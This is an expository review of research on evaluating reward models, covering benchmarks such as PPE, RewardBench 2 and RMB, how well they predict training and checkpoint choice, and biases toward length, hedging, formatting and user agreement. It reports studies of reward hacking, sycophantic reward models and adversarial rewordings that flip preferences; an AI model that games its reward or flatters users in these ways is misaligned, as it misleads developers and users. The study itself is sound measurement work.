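Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results best, with a reported overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt, which suggests that training exploits a reward model's weak spots. Among the correctness benchmarks, mathematics was the best predictor.

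These correlations are encouraging, but they come from only nine models. A standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 with nine observations runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also looked at many combinations of metric and domain, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be an overestimate. In the published figures, removing one model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between mean accuracy on the correctness pairs and Arena score from about 0.60 to about 0.33.

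Athene-RM-70B's ranking of the 20 models correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking, even though the reward model disagreed with a third of the individual votes, because many of its errors averaged out over thousands of comparisons. Frick and colleagues found that the model-ranking metrics had almost no correlation with the Arena results, so being good at such rankings doesn't make a reward model a good source of training pairs. They didn't test whether it makes one good at choosing between finished models, which is closer to what a developer choosing a checkpoint needs.

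RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. This may be partly because the team chose popular, high-performing reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Their scores vary little, so small quirks can make the correlation positive or negative. Contamination is another possible reason. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork, whose reward models topped the leaderboard, later removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The two Skywork models in the Arena experiment, which seem to predate that cleanup, both finished slightly below the starting model.

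### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced the ageing test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to give one good response a higher score than three bad ones. There are six domains:

- **Factuality**: spotting errors of fact, which two language models had to agree on before the team accepted a label.
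- **Precise instruction following**: constraints such as answering without the letter "u", which a program checks.
- **Math**: open-ended problems, whose labels the team checked by hand.
- **Safety**: refusing or complying where appropriate.
- **Focus**: telling a relevant answer from one to a slightly different question.
- **Ties**: questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't favour red over green by a wide margin.

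Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The new prompts are harder, but some of the drop comes from the format. A reward model must now score the good response above three wrong ones instead of one, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. If a model scores the good response above each wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. The real loss would be smaller, since the comparisons share the same good response and so aren't fully independent.

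Malik and colleagues then checked the benchmark against two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. The team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available fine-tuned model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly, at 0.87, with the accuracy of its choices. However, the team found stronger language models unsuitable for this test because too many of their responses were correct to show any difference between reward models. Late checkpoints of a good training run may cause the same problem.

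The other use was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples new responses from the language model and updates its weights to raise the responses' scores. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N accuracy | Benchmark average after PPO |
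|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with training prompts matching those used in PPO | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately weakened by reversing training labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 5 built on a different model, or trained on different prompts | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

RewardBench 2 identifies broken reward models, but it is almost no help in choosing among the nine good, well-matched ones, whose final results all fall within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was the best of all 17 at choosing among finished responses but one of the worst to train with. Training with it raised the Tulu model's score from 54.1 to only 54.5, while training with one of the three weakened reward models raised it to 56.4.

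RewardBench 2 scores correlate with PPO results at 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but at −0.72 when the three weakened models are excluded. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same family as the model it trains, and that developers should copy the training recipe of a leaderboard winner instead of downloading the model. Their PPO results are also somewhat inflated because they report the best intermediate checkpoint of each configuration, so a run that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good.

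Choosing among SFT checkpoints is closer to the best-of-N case, where the link is strong. The reward model only picks from existing responses and doesn't affect how they are generated. If the run trained on the reward model's score, the PPO results are also relevant.

### Do the benchmarks measure different things?

Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 reward models on four other tests: the original RewardBench, RM-Bench (which varies the style and length of the responses) and the two parts of PPE. The correlation between every pair of tests was between 0.89 and 0.98. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is strong convergent validity, since the tests use different prompts, responses and sources of labels.

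Discriminant validity looks much worse. PPE's human votes are supposed to represent what people like, and its correctness labels what is right, yet reward models' accuracies on the two correlate at 0.93. If this correlation were the only evidence, a developer could use either test as a measure of the other.

But the three weakened models inflate all of these figures. Their accuracies are so far below the rest on every test that they would produce a high correlation between almost any two. Recalculating from the published scores of the other 14 gives a different picture:

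| Pair of tests | All 17 reward models | Without the 3 weakened ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes and PPE correctness | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE human votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |

RewardBench 2 mostly rewards objectively correct answers, so its scores should agree more with the correctness labels than with the votes. They do, by a fair margin, among reward models that someone might actually use. Judging correctness and predicting votes therefore seem to be different abilities, but this conclusion is rough because it rests on only fourteen reward models, many of them trained on the same data from closely related starting points.

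A correlation across reward models in such a table means that models good at recognising correct answers also tend to be good at predicting votes. It doesn't show whether a given reward model will score a correct answer above a more appealing wrong one. Testing that requires pairs in which the wrong answer is more appealing.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs from 49 kinds of request, with GPT-4 labels that matched human annotators' about three quarters of the time. It also includes lists in which the reward model must rank the best response above all the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, had the highest accuracy on the helpfulness lists, at 70.5%, but only 51.8% on the harmlessness lists. Starling-RM-34B was ten points lower on helpfulness and nearly sixteen points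 higher on harmlessness, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

### A small specialist against large generalists

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, approaches the same problem from machine translation, an older field where researchers have spent years building metrics, small models that only rate translations. Gehrmann argues that people who build reward models rarely read this work. He tested one such metric, CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter model from 2022, on the hard translation subset of a multilingual version of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick which of two translations human raters scored higher. The previous best performers on this subset were GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B.

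| Accuracy (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi scored highest on translation into Chinese and within a point of the best on translation into German, but it did badly on translation into English in both language pairs. Although the results cover only these two pairs, they show that a small model built to judge one particular quality can judge it better than a much larger model with broad abilities.

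Gehrmann's other experiment supports the same conclusion. He asked several large language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised, then compared their answers with human judgements. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, while a model trained on earlier judgements from the same dataset reached 0.59. That training gave the model an obvious advantage, and Gehrmann notes that quirks in the annotations might explain part of the gap.

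A developer choosing a checkpoint for one quality, such as whether summaries stick to the source, should therefore try a dedicated measure of that quality before trusting a general preference score. Gehrmann goes further and questions whether general benchmarks for reward models are useful at all, because a reward model also reflects its developer's policies on matters such as refusals, which legitimately differ between organisations. This argument seems right for refusals but is less convincing for mathematics, where every developer wants the same answers.

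### How the test is built changes the prediction

Human preferences are hard to observe fully, so it is hard to say how much harm a reward model's errors do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a synthetic design. They trained ten reward models from the same starting point, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated one as the "golden" model, whose scores count as the truth, and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Using each of the ten as the golden model in turn gave them 90 pairs of a golden model and an imperfect copy.

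For every combination they improved a language model using the imperfect copy, by best-of-N or by PPO, and asked how much of the attainable gain it achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average golden score, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model improved with the copy, and $\pi^*$ is the model improved with the golden reward model.

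The copy's accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a Spearman correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive relationship, which understates the correlations a little, but they mainly emphasize that copies with nearly the same accuracy could lead to quite different results. They also ranked the most accurate copy's language model against its rivals. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so someone who chose the most accurate reward model would often have missed the one that led to the best language model.

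If each copy's score were the golden score plus independent normal noise, the setting of regressional Goodhart, this scatter wouldn't occur. Accuracy on random pairs would then be

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores (and $\pi$ is the number). An accuracy of 70% would mean a correlation of 0.59, and two copies with equal accuracy would be equally useful. Wen and colleagues found outliers that this simple account doesn't explain. With one golden model, heavier best-of-N selection almost never lowered the golden score. With another it did so for nearly every copy, including copies that were about as accurate as those in the first case.

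They then changed the accuracy test to see what made it a better predictor.

- **Which responses it compares.** For best-of-N, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO they set a very good response against a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the language model further, to where most responses are good. Using responses from the very model they were going to improve didn't consistently help.
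- **Which prompts it uses.** With best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the gain on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt managed only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO the figure for mathematics fell to 0.15.
- **How many responses it has per prompt.** Going from two to five raised the correlations slightly, for example from 0.64 to as much as 0.69 for PPO. The team also simulated the cost of labelling, using noisy pairwise comparisons generated from the golden scores. For a fixed number of these comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, though the benefit soon tailed off when the number was small, and they made little difference for PPO.

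The finding about very good responses matters most for late checkpoints, which tend to produce many of them. Accuracy on easy pairs is little help in judging these checkpoints. However, all ten reward models share a starting point and differ only in random label noise, so a bias they have in common, such as scoring long answers higher, is also part of the golden score and never counts as an error.

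### Later tests, and two reward models that diverged

The reward models in the 2024 experiments are now old, but researchers still use the tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) evaluates new designs on RewardBench 2, PPE and RMB. The tests are getting easier, though, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess instruction-following, describes RewardBench 2 as close to saturation. To support the claim that its own test is better, it correlates 15 judges' results with their success at best-of-8 selection.

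Best-of-N has become the usual way to justify a new benchmark. *PRMB* (2026), a test built from counselling dialogues, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results in its own field, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. With p-values of 0.036 and 0.067, that difference is far too small to mean much. The best-of-N results also measured only how closely the chosen reply resembled a reference counsellor's wording. The small difference counts in favour of RewardBench 2, which contains nothing designed for counselling.

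*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks, including 88.5% and 87.9% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. The team used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reward climbed steadily in both runs, but average performance on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. A developer who chose a checkpoint from the RRM-32B run by its reward would have picked one whose performance had collapsed.

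Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in the reasons behind the verdicts. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers the kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because the reply has bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each written assessment with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, it judged the reasoning wrong in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. This fits the idea that training amplified whatever superficial features RRM-32B was rewarding. But the comparison covers only two reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations as well as grading against them. The written assessments also may not reveal what drove the verdicts. Even so, these two models clearly show that equally accurate reward models can differ in usefulness.

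Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally bad. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, with one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers, they prove that some errors barely matter, such as those on answers the language model almost never writes, and that others help. If the model already writes a mediocre answer often, training can keep making that answer more likely and delay progress for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives this answer a low score steers the language model towards something better.

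They used the analysis to design versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does in training. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated better with results after RLHF, but the correlation could still be weak.

An error that helps training can spoil a comparison of checkpoints. Suppose poor, mediocre and excellent answers should score 0, 0.5 and 1, but a reward model wrongly scores mediocre answers at 0. One checkpoint always gives mediocre answers, so its true average is 0.5. Another gives excellent answers 30% of the time and poor ones otherwise, so its true average is 0.3. The reward model gives them average scores of 0 and 0.3, and a developer relying on those scores keeps the worse checkpoint. Success in training therefore doesn't prove that a reward model's scores are good for comparing checkpoints. Similarly, the fact that the weighted versions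 of accuracy predict training results doesn't make them better suited to checkpoint selection.

### From pairs of responses to checkpoint averages

All of these tests examine a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Checkpoint selection relies on the difference between two averages, which a small bias can decide, as in the earlier example of a bonus for length. Some of the tests can't detect a bias that is the same for everything a checkpoint writes. To see why, write the score of a response from checkpoint $k$ as

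$$s = q + b_k + e$$

where $q$ is the quality of the response, $b_k$ is an error that affects everything checkpoint $k$ writes, and $e$ is an error specific to the response. (The constant for each prompt cancels in both of the comparisons below.) When two responses to a prompt come from the same checkpoint, their scores differ by

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

and $b_k$ plays no part. The correctness half of PPE is built this way, and so are the instruction-following questions in RewardBench 2. Best-of-N results have the same property. For the averages of two checkpoints A and B over many prompts, it is the other way round:

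$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B \approx (\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

The errors on individual responses mostly average out, and the checkpoint-wide errors remain.

Errors of this kind occur between models. Malik and colleagues used their reward models to rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked their own family's output somewhat higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. If training gradually moves a model's writing towards that of the reward model's family, $b_k$ may rise from one checkpoint to the next without any change in quality.

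PPE's ranking of 20 language models comes closest to testing for model-wide errors, because its pairs compare responses from different models. Athene-RM-70B's correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking suggests that its model-wide errors are small compared with the differences among those models. But the models came from many developers and varied widely in ability, so the errors could still be too large for comparing neighbouring checkpoints.

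## What changes the score when a response is edited

Researchers can edit responses to find features that might bias the scores of everything a checkpoint writes. They change one feature of a response, keep the prompt and everything else the same, and score both versions with the same reward model. Any difference in score then comes from the edit. A correlation between length and score, for example, can't show that length itself raises the score, because longer answers may also be better in other ways.

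A score that measures reasoning should stay about the same when an edit changes only the layout or wording of a response, and should fall when an edit puts a wrong number into the working. Checking that layout and wording edits leave the score about the same is a test of discriminant validity.

Most edits change more than one property of a response. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that putting quotation marks around a response preserves its meaning but worsens its style, which could justify a lower score. They therefore usually edit both responses in a pair and check whether the better one still scores higher. This is a fair test of pairwise accuracy, but two checkpoints may differ in style, so a developer also needs to know how scores change when only one response is edited. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically but barely affected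 which response won.

### Two solutions to the same sum

Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a bakery has left after making 14 trays of 12 and selling 90. One solution is just "14 × 12 = 168, 168 − 90 = 78", which is correct. Another restates the problem, sets out its steps under headings and puts the answer in a box, but it miscalculates 14 × 12 as 158 and so gets 68.

If the polished wrong solution scores higher, presentation has outweighed correctness, although the mistake may still have lowered the score. If the scores are equal, either the two effects cancel or neither difference affects the score. If the terse correct solution scores higher, the cause may be its correctness or a bias towards short answers. To tell these explanations apart, the developer also needs to score a polished correct version and a terse wrong one. The scores below are invented.

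| What earns points | Terse, correct | Polished, wrong | Polished, correct | Terse, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Brevity (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Correctness (1), polish (1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Correctness (1), polish (2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Correctness (2), polish (0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The first two rows match on the original pair and differ only on the added versions.

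In the last row, every correct solution outscores every wrong one, so the reward model would rank all such pairs correctly. Its average scores could still favor a less accurate checkpoint. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 80% of such sums in a terse style and a later one solves 70% in a polished style. The early one averages 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the later one 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.9, so the developer keeps the later one. This happens whenever the bonus for polish (here 0.5) exceeds the points for correctness times the difference in accuracy (here 2 × 0.1 = 0.2).

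### Length, hedging and layout

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a Llama model solve each problem many times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often the correct solution outscored the wrong one.

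| Reward model | Correct solution at original length (%) | Correct solution lengthened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance unless the correct solution was also much longer, so its 83.7% is little evidence that it can judge mathematics. The four newer models favoured shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. Developers therefore can't assume that a preference model favours longer answers, and have to test the one they use.

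A 477-word answer to a school arithmetic problem is arguably worse than a short one, so a somewhat lower score could be reasonable. But if the score is supposed to measure correctness, a correct answer shouldn't score below a wrong one. The Llama model may also have introduced mistakes while rewriting, which would make the newer reward models look more biased than they are.

The same team tested hedging by starting short answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Across four sets of questions, this made the correct answer outscore a wrong one less often, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems. Penalising needless doubt about a correct answer is reasonable, but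 when the answer was wrong, the same model still scored the confident version higher more than 99% of the time. A checkpoint that learned to admit doubt would therefore lose points even where the doubt was justified.

Changing a response's layout can also change its score. In the original RewardBench, every correct mathematics solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one has it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A reward model that relied entirely on the format would have fallen below 5%, so most choices depended on something else, although the swap reversed more than a fifth of them.

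Formatting may also raise the scores from one reward model and lower those from another. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, reports that formatting lowered a Skywork model's scores by 0.95 standard deviations and raised those of another model, ArmoRM, by 0.91. Each figure is based on only two pairs of responses, too few to treat the result as more than an illustration.

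### Agreeing with the user

Researchers can also edit the prompt and leave the responses unchanged. Fein and colleagues did this to test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% (Skywork Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases.

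*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes sycophancy to the difficulty reward models have in telling real helpfulness from agreement. The AllenAI model fits this explanation. It sided with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time. DeBERTa fits it less well. It sided with correct suggestions only 60% of the time, even though it had picked those same answers when there was no suggestion. Adding a suggestion seems to have disrupted its scores in general, not just pulled them towards the user's opinion.

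This bias matters for checkpoint selection mainly if the held-out prompts contain users' opinions, because a checkpoint that gives in to users more often could then score higher.

### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the prompt and scored the solutions with four reward models trained to predict whether a mathematics solution is correct, not which answer people prefer. Three of the models score a solution step by step, and the team used the score of the last step. The fourth scores the solution as a whole. The problems came from five collections, ranging from GSM8K to OlympiadBench.

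The team altered what the reward model saw in several ways:

- They removed the question.
- They removed the first half of the solution's steps, or the last half.
- They removed every step and left only the final answer.
- They paired the solution with a different question.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

One study sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured the absolute change in score after each edit, using a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the question changed the scores least. Among the deletions, leaving only the final answer changed them most. Random numbers had a larger effect than a mismatched question, particularly on GSM8K. Removing the question also best preserved the ranking of solutions to the same question.

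They then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percent accuracy on four of the collections. The Skywork models selected from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and the Llama reward models selected from 8 solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, whole solution | Llama, step by step |
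|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps missing | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| A different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question. They add that the models may be better at ranking responses than at checking their logic.

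I think the evidence supports something weaker.

A solution usually repeats most of the question. The bakery solutions contain the numbers 14, 12 and 90 and show what to do with them, so a teacher could see that 14 × 12 isn't 158 without reading the question. If most wrong solutions contain errors like this, a careful checker would rank solutions well even without the question. Good rankings without the question may only show that the solutions could be checked on their own.

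The results for mismatched questions show that the reward models use the question when they have one, since substituting a different question eliminated the whole benefit of selection for both Llama models. A sound checker would have done the same, because every candidate is a wrong answer to the mismatched question and there is no reason to rank one above another. Similarly, replacing the numbers in the question usually makes the original solution wrong, so the score should fall a lot, but absolute changes don't show whether it rose or fell.

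Removing the question also made the Llama model that scores whole solutions lose 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain. Some of this loss may come from coherent solutions that answer the wrong question, such as how many rolls the bakery made in total, because nobody could catch that mistake from the solution alone.

Some of the results favour the paper's claim. With a mismatched question, Skywork 1.5B kept 1.0 point of its 2.1-point gain, so part of what it rewarded may have had nothing to do with the question. But these gains are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference. The large changes in score for bare answers suggest that the reward models rely on the written steps and don't work out the answer themselves. This is a limitation, though a model can check someone's working without being able to solve the problem alone.

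A more direct test would compare a correct solution with an equally coherent solution to a slightly different problem. Until someone runs this test on the preference model in question, a developer has more reason to rely on the score for detecting errors in a solution's steps than for detecting misread questions.

### Rewordings that reverse a choice

Even small wording changes can reverse a reward model's choice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for such changes in pairs of responses that four reward models had ranked correctly. One method finds the five words or word fragments in each response that most affect the scores and has GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. It repeats this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the worse response scores higher. Another method adds an endorsement to the worse response and a warning to the better one, such as that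 it may be harmful or misleading.

For a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, rewording reversed 41% of the correct choices on Anthropic's harmlessness data and 63% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Adding the warnings and endorsements reversed 36% on the harmlessness data and 85% on TruthfulQA. For Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, rewording reversed 53% of the correct choices on the harmlessness data, and adding the warnings and endorsements reversed 76%.

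These percentages overstate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept trying until a choice flipped or they ran out of attempts. The warnings are also a questionable test, since a reader could reasonably think less of an answer that ends with a warning that it is misleading. The rewordings are better evidence of instability, but they matter less for checkpoint averages than the percentages suggest, because random effects of wording largely cancel over many prompts.

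The study then used a sparse autoencoder to look for traces of these edits inside the reward models. This type of network represents another network's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the Skywork model on the harmlessness data, a classifier using these features told reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

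Repairing the scores was harder than detecting the edits. A correction learned from the same features restored 81% of the choices that the warnings and endorsements had reversed, but only about 20% of those that rewording had reversed. It also reversed 4% to 6% of the correct choices on unedited pairs.

### When sensitivity to style is an error

People value clarity as well as correctness. If two solutions to the bakery sum are both correct, most readers would probably choose the one that explains its steps, and a preference model that scores it higher predicts their choice accurately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that human preferences depend on context and involve trade-offs, which a reward model has to summarise in one number. Sensitivity to style is a fault only if someone treats the score as a measure of reasoning.

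This is a good defence of preference models, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the checkpoint that reasons best. It also doesn't cover every bias. The order in which a question lists its possible answers has no bearing on how clear the answer is, but when Fein and colleagues changed that order on GSM8K, Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last.

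A preference model can give style the wrong weight even when style matters to readers. To check this, a developer could show people the four versions of the bakery solution and compare their choices with the scores. If readers nearly always choose the terse correct solution over the polished wrong one, but the preference model doesn't score it higher, its scores are wrong even as predictions of preference.

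### Retraining and style corrections

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording by retraining it on paraphrases. They added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, $\tilde{y}$ is its paraphrase and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the result with ordinary training, with accuracy averaged over the edits in *reWordBench*.

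| Type of prompt | Ordinary training: original → edited (%) | With the penalty: original → edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on chat prompts but helped less on reasoning, and it lowered accuracy on unedited pairs throughout. Oddly, the improvement on reasoning prompts came entirely from edits other than paraphrasing. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy there by 5.5 points with the penalty and 4.9 without it.

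Fein and colleagues corrected length bias in existing reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activity over long correct solutions and over short ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. For lengthened correct solutions, the AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that its earlier accuracy had depended on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had apparently done little harm there.

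The same approach reduced the penalty for hedging but failed on sycophancy. It couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a Skywork reward model's scores and subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty had left both accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that accuracy and response length would have missed the problem.

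When retested, an earlier length correction that works on all prompts together cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, it left three of the four newer reward models with a stronger length bias than before, now against long answers. The second result is the relevant one for checkpoint selection, which compares responses to the same prompts.

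Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. They prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't provide this evidence, and recommend checking what the corrected score selects. A developer choosing a checkpoint can do this with little effort by comparing the highest-scoring checkpoint's answers with those of the other checkpoints for length, stated confidence and agreement with the user.

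## Whether average scores rank models by ability

Reward models that overrate layout or confidence in individual answers could still rank language models correctly, as long as the models differ in quality by more than the bias. To check this, researchers average each model's scores over the same prompts and compare the resulting ranking with an independent one. The independent ranking may be based on verifiable accuracy (the share of problems each model solves) or human preference (usually Chatbot Arena ratings). Scores that agree with Arena ratings don't necessarily agree with accuracy, and most studies test only one of the two.

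### About 40 small models

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) report the strongest evidence that average scores follow accuracy. They trained over 100 language models from scratch, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, and varied how much of each kind of training the models got. Pre-training used educational web pages, continued pre-training used mathematical text, and supervised fine-tuning used worked solutions. Some models also went through reinforcement learning, where a program checked the final answers, so no preference model influenced any of the training.

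The scores came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which is a preference model. Qi and colleagues call it an outcome reward model, but that term often means a model trained to predict whether a final answer is correct.

The test used six sets of problems. MATH and a cleaned-up version of GSM8K resemble the mathematics in the training data, and the other four cover reasoning about code, logic, tables and common sense. Each model wrote 16 answers to every problem. Qi and colleagues averaged the scores of each problem's 16 answers and counted a problem as solved if the most common final answer was correct.

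They then correlated average score with accuracy across all the models built on one 1-billion-parameter base, about 40 models judging by the training settings they describe. The Pearson correlations ranged from about 0.62 to 0.84, although they describe the one for StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, as low. They suggest that StrategyQA depends more on knowledge than on deduction, or that the reward model doesn't suit its questions. Validation perplexity, another way of expressing validation loss, had almost no correlation with accuracy.

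If scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.62 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also more accurate about 71% of the time. At a correlation of 0.84, this rises to about 82%.

Qi and colleagues conclude that such scores can reliably stand in for labelled tests during SFT and reinforcement learning. They recommend using the scores where good test examples are scarce, or where a program can't easily extract and check the final answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cite the result as an established correlation. However, three of them also co-wrote *EvoLM*, and their own experiments use reward models to select answers and train models, not to rank finished models.

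The score may also detect a decline. In models pre-trained on more than 160 billion tokens, both the score and accuracy on the four less familiar problem sets fell after SFT and reinforcement learning.

### Same size, mixed training

The stage of training might explain these correlations, though model size can't, because all of the models have 1 billion parameters. Roughly a third of the 40 models had only SFT, and the others also had reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy considerably. For one SFT model, for example, it raised majority-vote accuracy from 14.2% to 22.5% on mathematics and from 25.6% to 31.6% on the other problems. If reinforcement learning also raised the scores, score and accuracy would be correlated across the 40 models even if they weren't correlated within either group.

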